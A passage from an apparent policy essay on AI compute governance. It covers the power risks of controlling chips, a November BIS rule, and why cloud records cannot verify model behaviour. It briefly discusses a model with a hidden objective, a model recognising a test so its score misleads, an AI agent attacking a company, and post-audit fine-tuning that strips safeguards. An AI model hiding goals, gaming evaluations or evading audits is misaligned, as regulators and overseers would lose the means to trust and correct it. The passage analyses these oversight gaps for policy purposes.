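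A more serious objection is that whoever controls the chips gains power over everyone who needs them. A government could deny computing power to its critics or to competitors of the companies it favours. Some cloud companies could also gain power, because they would hold records on rival developers and have a legal reason to cut those rivals off. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because the rules would reach so few companies. But those few include most of the main competitors in frontier AI, so this is only partly reassuring.

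Baker and colleagues are most cautious about mechanisms that can enforce rules as well as check compliance, such as a way to disable chips remotely, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Sastry and colleagues call for procedural safeguards and regular reviews of which technologies the rules should cover, though they disagree among themselves about which of their proposals would be desirable.

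The November rule shows how quickly a government can use this power. BIS put it into force at once and is accepting public comments for two months, until 19 January 2027. Governments often act this quickly on national security, and advance warning might have set off a rush to buy chips. But a consultation requirement offers limited protection if an agency can act first and consult afterwards. Morrison Foerster also says that BIS makes contestable claims in the rule about whether some earlier data centre arrangements were legal.

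### What infrastructure records can show about behaviour

Suppose two developers each train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and one of the models has a hidden objective. Both runs take 3.6 × 10^25 operations and about 25 million chip-hours. The cloud providers' records, the chips' locations and their power use would look the same for both. Infrastructure oversight therefore can't close the audit gap by itself, because it doesn't give verifiers the evidence they lack about a model's internals or training.

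Baker and colleagues write that even if inspectors can confirm that a model used less than a certain amount of computation or scored below a certain level on a test, someone still has to show that the rule addresses the real danger. If the model can recognise the test, for instance, its score would be misleading even if inspectors verified it perfectly.

An auditor who tests a model through an interface usually has to trust that the developer will release the same model. If chips or monitoring devices could confirm which model produced a set of outputs, the auditor could check that the released model was the one they had tested. Inspectors could also confirm that a developer had run the safety tests it reported. Cloud providers can't make these checks with their current records, and the technology that might allow them is still under development.

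Records of computing use may also help after something goes wrong. If an AI agent attacks a company from rented servers, a provider that has verified its customers can tell investigators who was paying for the servers. This would have mattered less in the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic investigated themselves, but it could matter a great deal if the developer or customer responsible stayed silent.

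Small changes to a model are the hardest to track. A developer could pass an audit and then fine-tune the model using less than 1% of the original computation. That work could be hard to distinguish from the millions of chip-hours the company uses to serve customers, yet it might remove the safeguards the auditor had tested. A regulator could require developers to report such changes and have the model tested again, but today's infrastructure records would be of little use in identifying developers that failed to report them.
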